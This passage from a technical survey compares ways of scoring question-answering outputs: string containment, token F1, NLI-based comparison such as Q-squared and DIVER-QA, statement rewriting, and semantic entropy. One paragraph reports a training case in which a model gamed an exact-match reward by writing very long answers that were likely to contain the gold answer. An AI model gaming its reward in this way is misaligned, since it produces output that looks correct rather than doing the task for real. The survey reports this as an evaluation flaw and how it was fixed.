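The patterns may also miss a new system's correct answers, because TREC's organisers compiled the patterns from participants' answers. Lin measured a similar effect for the lists of supporting documents, which the organisers compiled in the same way. Without the documents contributed by the best system of 2003 and other systems from the same organisation, the best system's score fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it in seventh place.

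### Containment for long answers

Containment ignores the extra words in a full-sentence answer. In EVOUNA, it agreed with human verdicts about as often as an LLM judge of the time. The table gives the percentage of each method's verdicts on Natural Questions answers that matched the human annotation. Two columns use GPT-3.5 as the judge, the first with a simple yes/no prompt and the second with a prompt to reason step by step.

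| System that answered | Containment | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | GPT-3.5, step by step | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 69.5 | 80.4 | 95.5 |

Containment did better than the simple prompt for three of the four systems, and much better for Bing Chat, whose long replies and unusual formatting seem to have made the judge less accurate. GPT-3.5 also made errors that containment cannot make. It accepted "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy" for a question about the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the gold answer was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh".

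This is weak evidence against LLM judges in general. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 did better than containment for two systems, and newer judges, such as the one Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used in 2026, are far more accurate.

The best-known weakness of containment is that it marks an answer correct even when the answer mentions the gold answer only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", where the gold answer is Edward Hopper. The study, which tests whether chatbots correct their errors when users object, still used containment as its main score because an LLM judge had missed an accuracy target set in advance. To catch negated gold answers, Tran had a language model read the long answers from one system, Mistral, and searched the other systems' answers for negation words.

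The details of the matching rule also matter. A program that searches for characters instead of whole words will find the gold answer "no" inside "I don't know". Tran's version requires whole words, but also accepts a candidate that appears inside the gold answer. It therefore accepts "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci", but would also accept "rain" for "infrequent rain".

Token recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the candidate, is a graded alternative. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) compared string scores with an LLM judge's scores on 171,228 answers. As the systems received more documents, their answers became longer, and exact match and token F1 gradually fell. When the documents came from different kinds of sources, token recall and the judge's scores both rose.

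The judge in this study accepted every exact match and another 32% of all answers. Ross and colleagues had instructed it to accept an answer that contained the gold answer in unclear cases, so its agreement with token recall partly reflects those instructions.

### Continued use in 2025 and 2026

String scores remain common on older benchmarks with short answers. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and notes that many TriviaQA questions have a fairly well-defined short answer. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) reports exact match and token F1 on both benchmarks and on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Its TriviaQA scorer accepts any listed alias of the answer. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses containment on all three benchmarks and five others.

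String scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training favours those with higher scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists both exact match and token F1 as rewards for systems that learn to use a search engine. *Search-R1* (2025) uses exact match instead of a neural reward model, citing the extra computation and complexity a neural model would add and how sensitive large-scale training is to the form of the reward. *SIGHT* (2026) and *SAAS* (2026) use token F1.

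A model in training can also exploit a flawed string score. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that an exact-match reward led its model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match would score those answers 0, so the reward presumably accepted a gold answer inside a longer text. The developers switched to token F1, which penalises the extra words.

Researchers sometimes keep string matching because they aren't sure an LLM judge would be reliable. *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers 20 languages of Indonesia, scores open questions by containment. It also tries an LLM judge because containment may be too strict, but questions whether such a judge is reliable in languages with little training data.

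Other benchmarks have answers too varied for string matching. The gold answers in *MemLens* (2026), a memory test for models that process images and text, include counts, dates, rankings and refusals, and models often surround a correct answer with several sentences of explanation. *MemLens* uses an LLM judge for its main score but still defines a containment score.

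## Comparing answers by entailment with the question attached

An NLI model compares statements, and a short answer such as "LA" is not a statement. The simplest solution is to put the question before each answer, so that the model receives two texts that differ only in the answer.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) used this comparison to test whether a chatbot's reply is faithful to the text the chatbot was supposed to draw on, such as a sentence from Wikipedia. Earlier methods that checked summaries in a similar way compared the answers by token F1.

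### How Q-squared scores a reply

Q-squared works in four steps:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. In "coffee is very acidic", it marks "coffee".
2. A question-generation model writes questions to which the marked phrase is the answer, such as "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer to each question in the source, and can also report that there is none.
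4. An NLI model, trained on Bowman and colleagues' sentence pairs, compares the answer from the source with the phrase from the reply.

In the coffee example, the source describes coffee as only slightly acidic. The question-answering model finds nothing there that is very acidic, so the question scores 0.

Many generated questions are poor, so Q-squared filters them. The question-answering model answers each question from the reply, and Q-squared discards the question unless the answer is exactly the phrase used to generate that question. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", because a chatbot's small talk has no source to check it against. Q-squared generates five questions for each phrase and keeps the highest-ranked one that passes.

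The comparison in the fourth step follows a fixed rule:

- If the two answers consist of the same words, the question scores 1.
- If the source contains no answer, the question scores 0.
- In all other cases, the premise is the question followed by the source's answer, and the hypothesis is the question followed by the reply's answer. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If the label is neutral, the score is the token F1 of the two answers.

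Honovich and colleagues give the example of a reply with "LA" where the source has "Los Angeles". The premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" and the hypothesis is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? LA". An NLI model that equates the two names labels this pair as entailment, so the question scores 1. Token F1 would give it 0 because the answers share no words.

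A reply's score is the average of the scores for its questions. Suppose a source says that a museum opened in Los Angeles in 1983 and shows paintings, and a chatbot replies that it opened in LA in 1985 and shows modern paintings. If the NLI model labels every pair correctly, the scores for the three questions are as follows.

| Question | Source | Reply | NLI label | Score with NLI | Token F1 only |
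|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the museum open? | Los Angeles | LA | entailment | 1 | 0 |
| When did the museum open? | 1983 | 1985 | contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| What does the museum show? | paintings | modern paintings | neutral | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average | | | | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The third pair is neutral because the source doesn't specify whether the paintings are modern. With a cut-off of 0.5, Q-squared would accept this reply despite its wrong date, because two good scores outweigh a bad one in the average. Token F1 would reject the reply, but partly because it doesn't count "LA" as a match.

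Some replies produce no usable question. This happened with 6–8% of the replies that Honovich and colleagues selected for their tests and about 20% of a random sample, which contained more small talk. In these cases, the NLI model compares the entire source with the entire reply, and the score is 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The paper is inconsistent about which text is the premise. Using the source fits the purpose better, since the aim is to check whether the source supports the reply.

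### Tests with and without NLI

Honovich and colleagues tested Q-squared on replies from two chatbots, MemNet and dodecaDialogue. The conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which each reply should draw on a given Wikipedia sentence. Three of the authors labelled 1,088 replies as faithful or unfaithful to that sentence. They agreed closely on a sample of 100 that all three labelled. Many of the unfaithful replies are hard to detect by counting shared words. For example, one reply reverses the source's claim that Italian cuisine influenced French cuisine.

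The researchers ran Q-squared both with the NLI model and with token F1 in its place. They also ran the same NLI model on whole texts, without questions. The table gives the results in percent, with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Faithful replies accepted | Unfaithful replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-squared with NLI | 77.3 | 67.9 | 86.7 |
| Q-squared with token F1 only | 73.1 | 55.2 | 91.0 |
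| NLI on whole texts | 65.3 | 46.8 | 83.7 |

Each accuracy figure is the unweighted average of the two percentages beside it, so the test set must have been half faithful and half unfaithful. That matches the 600 replies the annotators collected first, 150 of each kind per chatbot, rather than the full 1,088. If those 600 were the test set, Q-squared accepted about 38 more of the 300 faithful replies with NLI than without it, but also about 13 more of the 300 unfaithful ones.

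The average scores show the same pattern. NLI raised the scores of faithful replies most, but it raised the scores of unfaithful replies too.

| Replies | Token F1 only | With NLI |
|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue, faithful | 0.516 | 0.696 |
| dodecaDialogue, unfaithful | 0.159 | 0.238 |
| MemNet, faithful | 0.661 | 0.756 |
| MemNet, unfaithful | 0.123 | 0.135 |

Because NLI raises scores in general, part of its 4-point advantage in accuracy may come from the cut-off, which Honovich and colleagues chose arbitrarily. A lower cut-off might have suited the token F1 version better. But the gap between the scores of faithful and unfaithful replies, which does not depend on a cut-off, also grew with NLI, from 0.36 to 0.46 for dodecaDialogue and from 0.54 to 0.62 for MemNet.

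Q-squared's performance depends only partly on how it compares answers. The source had no answer to 55% of the questions generated from dodecaDialogue's unfaithful replies and 62% of those from MemNet's, compared with 15% and 10% for faithful replies. Q-squared scores unanswerable questions 0 without comparing answers, which helps explain why it beat whole-text NLI by 8 points even when it used token F1 for the comparison.

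The researchers also tested Q-squared on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about news articles, Wikipedia pages and fun facts. People had rated 260 replies for how well they used the information provided, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and Q-squared's scores was 0.458 with NLI and 0.393 without it. This is better evidence for NLI than the accuracy figures, because correlation doesn't depend on a cut-off.

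NLI made almost no difference to the ranking of systems. Honovich and colleagues simulated five systems by sampling from the labelled replies, with between 5% and 25% of each system's replies unfaithful, and checked whether the scores ranked them correctly. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.980 with NLI and 0.971 without it, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 1 for both. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so both versions usually ranked all five systems correctly. The average correlation for whole-text NLI was lower, at 0.922.

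Smaller models for generating and answering questions barely changed the system-level correlation, at 0.972 and 0.980. Honovich and colleagues did not try a different NLI model, so it is unclear how much the answer comparison depends on the one they used.

Some of Q-squared's errors come from the questions it generates, so no method of comparing answers could fix them. In one conversation, a chatbot replied "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", which used its source correctly. Q-squared generated the question "What is purple?" and took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, while the source gave a different one. The filter for personal remarks missed this case because it checks for "my" in the question, and the word was in the answer.

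The list of questions and answers makes an error like this easy to find, and it can also explain a correct rejection. When a chatbot stated that pandas are "reliant on vulnerable species", Q-squared generated the question "What are they reliant on?" and found the answer "conservation" in the source. A developer can see from that question and answer what was wrong with the reply, which a single score for the whole text would not show.

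### Q-squared and whole-text NLI with larger models

Honovich also led *TRUE* (2022), a broader comparison of methods for checking generated text. It used 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, factual claims and paraphrases, all labelled by people for whether each text was faithful to its source. The researchers rebuilt Q-squared, using T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, for all three of Q-squared's tasks. They also trained T5-11B to perform NLI on whole texts, and included SummaC, which applies NLI to pairs of sentences and combines the results.

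They measured each method by ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Multiplied by 100, it is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect separation. It doesn't require choosing a cut-off score. The averages below cover nine of the eleven datasets, because SummaC's NLI model was trained on data from the other two.

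| Method | Average | Q-squared's own data | News summaries (QAGS-XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-squared | 80.7 | 80.9 | 70.9 |
| NLI on whole texts | 81.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Average of all three scores | 86.0 | 82.8 | 84.8 |

With larger models, whole-text NLI caught up with Q-squared on average. Model size accounted for part of the improvement, since a smaller version of the same model averaged 76.8. Q-squared remained well ahead on the chatbot replies from its original test and was significantly better than every other method on three datasets, while whole-text NLI was significantly better on three others. Averaging the three methods' scores worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that they make different errors.

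*TRUE* did not include a version of Q-squared that used token F1 instead of NLI to compare answers. Its results are therefore evidence about whether generating questions is worthwhile, but not about how to compare the answers.

The researchers also found real cases of the problem shown in the museum example. One news source reported that French police had questioned a presidential candidate and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated summary changed this to claims that she had worked illegally. Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so Q-squared gave the summary a high score. The researchers suggest using the lowest score instead of the average. That would have caught the wrong date in the museum reply, but one bad question would then be enough to reject a faithful text.

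The difference of less than one point between Q-squared and whole-text NLI is too small to rank them, partly because the human labels contain errors. The *TRUE* researchers found wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples that all three methods had misjudged, and in 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked 160 examples from each of four *TRUE* datasets, not including Q-squared's. Several language models labelled the examples, and two of that paper's authors reviewed each one where the models disagreed with the original label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the examples where the models agreed with the original label.

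### Scoring benchmark answers with NLI and containment

Q-squared compares two short phrases extracted by programs, but on a benchmark the gold answer may be one word and the candidate several sentences long. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) tested whether an ordinary NLI model could handle this case without training on question-answering evaluation. They used a version of DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, that was already trained on 885,242 pairs of texts from 33 datasets.

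The input again has two parts. The premise is the question and the candidate answer, labelled "question:" and "answer:". The hypothesis is the question and the gold answer, with the gold answer labelled "ground truth:". The score is the probability the model assigns to entailment.

In one of their examples, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality, and the gold answer is "yes". Mistral-7B, a small language model, answered that one is an American director and the other was an American filmmaker, and that both are of the same nationality. This reply is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and token F1. It also fails containment because it doesn't include the word "yes". With the question attached, the gold answer becomes the claim that the two men shared a nationality, which the reply entails.

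Balamurali and Cheng found that the NLI model sometimes missed a gold answer that was present word for word in a long reply. They therefore added a containment flag, which is 1 if the gold answer appears in the candidate and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes/no outcome, combines the two signals:

z = w₁ × entailment probability + w₂ × containment flag

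probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program accepts the answer if this probability is at least 0.5. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, but do not report their values. The formula as printed seems to lack a constant term. Without one, if both weights are positive, z can never be negative, so the probability would always be at least 0.5 and the program would accept every answer. The fitted version presumably includes a negative constant.

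The flag can change the verdict. Suppose the constant is −3, w₁ is 5 and w₂ is 2. If a candidate has an entailment probability of 0.5 and does not contain the gold answer, its z is −3 + 2.5, or −0.5. The probability that it is correct is 0.38, so the program rejects it. If the candidate contains the gold answer, z rises to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, so the program accepts it.

The flag shares the weaknesses of containment, but a misleading flag does not by itself decide the verdict, because the NLI model also contributes to the score.

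### Results on DIVER-QA

Balamurali and Cheng built a new test set, DIVER-QA, because earlier sets of human verdicts covered few language models and few types of question. They took 120 questions from each of five benchmarks: SQuAD, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, AdversarialQA (questions written to be difficult for models) and MedQA (questions from medical exams). Five language models, ranging from Phi-3-mini, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered all 600 questions, for a total of 3,000 answers. Three annotators judged whether each answer matched the gold answer, and the majority decided. Pairs of annotators usually agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

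The NLI model matched the human verdict on 83.6% of the answers, and on 84.5% with the containment flag. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model used as an LLM judge, also reached 83.6%. BEM, a matching model trained by Bulian and colleagues, reached 82.3%.

Balamurali and Cheng also report agreement F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between two sets of yes/no verdicts. Using these figures and accuracy, we can work out that people accepted about 73% of the answers, and what kind of errors each method made.

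| Method | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI with containment flag | 84.5% | 0.660 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.641 | 18% | 13% |
| NLI | 83.6% | 0.654 | 19% | 9% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.555 | 13% | 32% |

A program that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 73% on this data, so the four methods are less impressive than their accuracy suggests. Similar accuracy can also hide large differences between methods. BEM is only about a percentage point less accurate than NLI, but it accepted roughly a third of the wrong answers, while NLI accepted fewer than a tenth. NLI was the strictest of the four, but with the flag it accepted about 46 more correct answers and about 18 more wrong ones.

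NLI with the flag beat GPT-4o by 27 answers out of 3,000, which may be chance. The test also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because Balamurali and Cheng required the LLM judges to reply with a single 0 or 1 and no reasoning. They blame this restriction for the verdicts of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which were almost unrelated to the human ones. GPT-4o did far better, but it might have improved further with room to reason, as GPT-3.5 did on some of the answers in EVOUNA. The result shows that a small NLI model can match a restricted judge from 2024 at a fraction of the cost, but not how NLI compares with the best judges available now.

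Token F1 was only 28.5% accurate, mostly because of the cut-off. The researchers used 0.5 for every method, and full-sentence answers rarely score that high on token F1, so it rejected nearly everything. BERTScore reached 48.8% with the same cut-off. A tuned cut-off would probably have helped both.

The better methods were right more than 90% of the time on SQuAD but only 65–74% of the time on MedQA. Balamurali and Cheng observe that methods given the question did better than those without it, and consider access to the question a major reason. This is plausible, but the methods differ in many other ways. Neither Balamurali and Cheng nor Honovich and colleagues report testing the same NLI model with and without the question, so how much the question contributes has not been measured.

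The abstract and conclusion of *Revisiting NLI* give a higher accuracy, 89.9%, for both GPT-4o and NLI with the flag. This cannot be the overall accuracy on DIVER-QA, because the detailed results show that the accuracy of NLI with the flag ranged from 82.7% to 86.5% across the five language models, and the overall figure cannot exceed the highest of these. Agreement F1 for the same models ranged from 0.868 to 0.908, so the 89.9% could be a mislabelled agreement F1. It could also be left over from an earlier draft. Balamurali and Cheng do not explain it, but the 84.5% in their main results is consistent with everything else they report.

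Both methods attach the question, but they test entailment in opposite directions. Q-squared uses the source's answer, which stands in for the gold answer, as the premise and the reply's answer as the hypothesis. This order favours vaguer answers. Balamurali and Cheng use the candidate as the premise and the gold answer as the hypothesis, which favours more detailed answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that rewrites each question and answer as a single statement, then tests entailment in both directions.

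## Turning answers into statements, and which way the entailment must run

Putting the question before each answer gives an NLI model inputs like "Where is the TV show The Curse of Oak Island filmed? Oak Island", which is a question followed by a phrase. NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of statements, so their training data may include few texts of this form.

In statement rewriting, a program combines the question and one answer into a single sentence, such as "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island". It does the same with the other answer, and the NLI model then compares the two statements.

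### How a program rewrites a question and answer

In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) developed statement rewriting to create more training data for NLI models, rather than to score answers. They used the passages in question-answering datasets as premises and the rewritten answers as hypotheses.

Their first program followed grammatical rules. One of their examples is the question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's". To rewrite it, a program has to:

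1. find the question word "where", the main verb "go" and the auxiliary "does";
2. work out that "where" belongs with "go" and not with "buy";
3. delete "does" and change "go" to "goes";
4. insert the answer after the verb, with a suitable preposition.

The result is "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries". The last step is hard to write rules for. The program wrote that Madonna was born "in August 16, 1958", and no simple rule explains why people work "at WHO" but "at the UN".

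Demszky and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to write statements or correct the program's drafts. They collected about 100,000 examples, mostly from SQuAD, and trained a neural model on them. Across five datasets, the neural model exactly matched a human-written statement 49% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the rule-based program. These figures understate the quality of both, since a statement can often be written well in more than one way. Crowdworkers rated the grammar of the neural model's statements at 3.9 out of 5, the rule-based program's at 3.8 and the human ones at 4.6. They also rated completeness, where both programs came within 0.3 points of the human score of 4.8.

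Clumsy grammar probably does little harm when a program compares two answers, because both statements tend to contain the same mistake. A change of meaning is more serious. Given a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, the neural model produced "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race". If it changed the verb for only one of the two answers, the NLI model might reject a correct candidate.

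A template prevents this. *Weakly-Supervised Visual-Retriever-Reader for Knowledge-based Question Answering* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses templates to score answers to questions about images. Its program rewrites each question once, with a blank for the answer, so "Who invented this device?" becomes "_ invented this device". It fills the blank with the gold answer to make the premise and with the candidate to make the hypothesis, so the two statements can differ only in the answer. But the sentence cannot adapt to the answer. One template, "The food in the photo contains _ healthy vitamins", is awkward whatever goes in the blank.

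### Checking answers against a passage

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, tested whether rewriting helps an NLI model. They checked each answer against its source passage instead of a gold answer, in four steps:

1. A question-answering model trained on Natural Questions extracts an answer from the passage.
2. A language model trained on the statements from Demszky and colleagues rewrites the question and answer as one sentence, the hypothesis.
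3. Another model takes the passage sentence that contains the answer and makes it understandable on its own, for example by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". This is the premise.
4. An NLI model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.

For a question about who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, the extracted answer, "Ted Danson", is correct. The NLI model rejects it because the passage sentence states that Danson plays Michael, but not that Michael is the bad guy. The answer would have passed a comparison with the gold answer, but the passage check is stricter because it requires evidence for every part of the question.

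The researchers ranked answers by entailment probability and measured the F1 score of the highest-ranked ones. Rewriting the question and answer as a statement gave better results, on average over five datasets, than placing the answer after the question. The paper plots this gain as curves but does not give the numbers.

The gain may also be smaller when the comparison is with a gold answer. In this test, only the hypothesis contained a question, and the premise was an ordinary sentence. In Q-squared, both texts begin with the question, so they have the same unusual form. Chen, Choi and Durrett did not test that arrangement.

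### When rewriting fails

The rewriting model made two kinds of mistake, one of which happened when the answer was of the wrong type. For the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the question-answering model returned "Mike Pence", and the rewriting model produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That statement was true at the time, and a passage could easily support it, but it does not answer the question.

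The other happened with long questions, such as one that explained that Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party after losing the Republican nomination, then asked what else the party was called. The rewriting model copied the explanation and left out the answer. This would be particularly harmful when comparing a candidate with a gold answer, because if the rewriting model dropped both answers, the two statements would be identical and the NLI model would accept any candidate. A program can catch many such cases by checking that each answer still appears in its statement.

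Such failures were rare. Chen, Choi and Durrett examined 300 errors made by their best NLI model, 100 from each of three datasets, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewriting of the question and answer | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty rewriting of the passage sentence | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Mistake by the NLI model | 51 | 16 | 68 |
| Correct answer, but the passage does not support it | 23 | 42 | 2 |
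| Correct answer, but the support is elsewhere in the passage | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Acceptable answer that differs in extent from the gold answer | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect gold answer | 5 | 11 | 10 |

Faulty rewriting of the question and answer caused only 7 of the 300 errors. The NLI model itself caused 135, and in 109 of those it rejected a correct answer. In another 49, the model accepted a reasonable answer that the dataset counted as wrong, such as "Branson, Missouri" where the dataset had "Branson". The researchers also defend the 67 rejections of correct answers that the passage did not support, since a user shown that passage would have no reason to believe the answer.

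### NLI models without question-answering data

The NLI model needed training on question-answering data to do this well. A model trained only on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text, performed reasonably on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage. It rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for those questions and accepted 82.5% of the gold answers to the answerable questions. But models trained only on NLI data did poorly when the researchers used them to rank answers across all five datasets. Chen, Choi and Durrett conclude that such models cannot verify answers effectively by themselves.

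The researchers then ran the training questions from Natural Questions through the same four steps and labelled each pair by whether the extracted answer was correct. An NLI model trained on these pairs ranked answers about as well as the question-answering model's own confidence. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and raised F1 from 81.6 to 87.1 on the 20% of questions with the most confident answers.

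This is weaker evidence against using NLI models to compare two answers. A passage sentence can differ from the hypothesis in many ways, and it may lack information the question takes for granted. Two statements made from the same question differ mainly in the answer. In that easier setting, Balamurali and Cheng's off-the-shelf NLI model was as accurate as GPT-4o.

### Four decision rules

Once both answers are statements, the evaluator needs a rule for turning entailment labels into a verdict. The four simple options are to require that the candidate entail the gold answer, that the gold answer entail the candidate, both, or at least one.

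The table applies them to the question about *The Curse of Oak Island*, with "Oak Island" as the gold answer. The last candidate, a different Canadian province, is wrong.

| Candidate | Candidate entails gold | Gold entails candidate | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Island | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Oak Island, Nova Scotia | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Nova Scotia | reject | accept | reject | accept |
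| Prince Edward Island | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The first rule accepts answers that add detail, and the second accepts answers that leave it out. Requiring both rules accepts only answers with the same content as the reference, while requiring either one rejects only the answer that names the wrong province. Whether these rules reward vague or padded answers depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

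Balamurali and Cheng use the first rule. Q-squared uses the second, and so do Luo and colleagues. Their method gives "locomotive" a score of 0.63 where the main gold answer is "steam locomotive", and "fuel" a score of 0.61 where "gasoline" is one of the gold answers. The original scoring gave both answers 0. The change raised their best system's overall score from 39.2 to 47.3, but they do not report how often people would agree with the extra credit. They also exclude answers with numbers, because the rewritten statements alone do not show whether two numbers are close enough.

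The Oak Island table depends on how much geography the NLI model applies. "Filmed on Oak Island" entails "filmed in Nova Scotia" only for a reader who knows where the island is. But for that reader, "Oak Island" also entails "Oak Island, Nova Scotia", so the second candidate would pass all four rules. The table applies that fact to "Nova Scotia" but not to "Oak Island, Nova Scotia", and real models can be inconsistent in the same way.

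All four rules also treat "neutral" and "contradiction" alike, since neither label counts as entailment. An evaluator could instead reject only candidates that contradict the gold answer. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, tried something similar with passages instead of gold answers, ranking answers by how strongly the passage entailed them or how little it contradicted them. For the most confident 20% of extracted answers, average F1 was 67.6 with entailment and 68.3 with contradiction, so the two signals were about equally useful. Against a gold answer, a rule based only on contradiction would be very lenient, because it would accept "an island" or any other vague answer compatible with the gold one.

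### The two-way test in semantic entropy

The rule that entailment must run in both directions became common through a method for measuring a language model's uncertainty. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) had a model answer the same question several times, usually ten. If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably unsure. Differences in wording alone, as between "Paris" and "It's Paris", don't matter, so the method first groups answers that mean the same thing.

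Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer without rewriting the answer. To save time, their program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

The uncertainty score, called semantic entropy, is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Once the first two are in one group with a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

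Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples from each of two datasets by hand. The two-way test agreed with their labels on 92.7% of the examples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. Plain concatenation can therefore work well, at least for short answers from one model to one question. When the researchers used a setting that made the model's output more random, many answers were nonsensical, and the test's accuracy on a sample of 100 fell to 61%.

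The two-way rule suits this task because grouping requires a symmetric relation and none of the sampled answers serves as the gold answer. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, not entailment, to judge correctness, counting an answer as correct if its score against the gold answer was above 0.3.

Others have since applied the two-way test to gold answers. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a method for deciding when a model should withhold an answer, normally judges correctness by sentence similarity. In additional tests on TriviaQA, it counts an answer as correct only if the answer and the gold answer entail each other. The test is harsher in this role because it can mark a correct answer wrong, whereas in semantic entropy, separating two compatible answers only makes the model look a little less certain.

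*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example of this strictness. Two answers correctly describe the key traits of mammals, but the two-way test puts them in different groups because one adds "like humans and dogs". The paper instead proposes comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by embeddings, without an NLI model.

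The two-way test may not need a large language model. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested entailment with either a language model or a smaller NLI model and compared the resulting groupings with human ones. The two models' results differed by at most 0.10 on any measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, and neither model was consistently better.

### Accepting entailment in either direction

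Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, argue that an acceptable answer need not be equivalent to the gold answer. It can be more specific or more general. They test entailment in both directions and place each candidate in one of four groups, from best to worst:

1. superior: the candidate entails the gold answer, but not the reverse;
2. equivalent: each entails the other;
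3. inferior: the gold answer entails the candidate, but not the reverse;
4. incorrect: neither entails the other.

Their evaluator accepts the first three groups, which is the "either" rule. It uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022–23, for both steps. Given a prompt with two examples, GPT-3.5 rewrites a question and answer as a statement. Given a second prompt with two statements, it labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". In one case, the question is where the body best absorbs iron, the gold answer is "in the duodenum" and the candidate is "the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the gold statement entails the candidate's but not vice versa. The candidate therefore counts as inferior, but the evaluator accepts it, as the human annotator did.

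Yao and Barbosa tested the evaluator on EVOUNA. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human verdicts on Natural Questions. The "small models" column uses the same rule with Llama-2-7B for rewriting and DeBERTa for entailment. In the next column, GPT-3.5 judges the answers directly, using the best of four improved prompts for each system.

| System that answered | String matching | Either rule, GPT-3.5 | Either rule, small models | GPT-3.5, direct | Second human |
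|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 89.7 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 95.5 |

For ChatGPT-4's answers, the entailment evaluator closed about half the gap between string matching and a second human. It improved on string matching for every system, by 6 points on average. On TriviaQA, where string matching was already more accurate, the gain was 2 to 4 points for the four language models.

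With small models, the average gain on Natural Questions was less than 1 point, and the evaluator did slightly worse than string matching for DPR+FiD and Bing Chat. Much of the improvement therefore came from using GPT-3.5. The test cannot show whether GPT-3.5 helped more with rewriting or with judging entailment, because the small version replaced both the rewriting model and the NLI model. Chen, Choi and Durrett's error counts suggest that entailment is the more likely weak point, though they used a different rewriting model.

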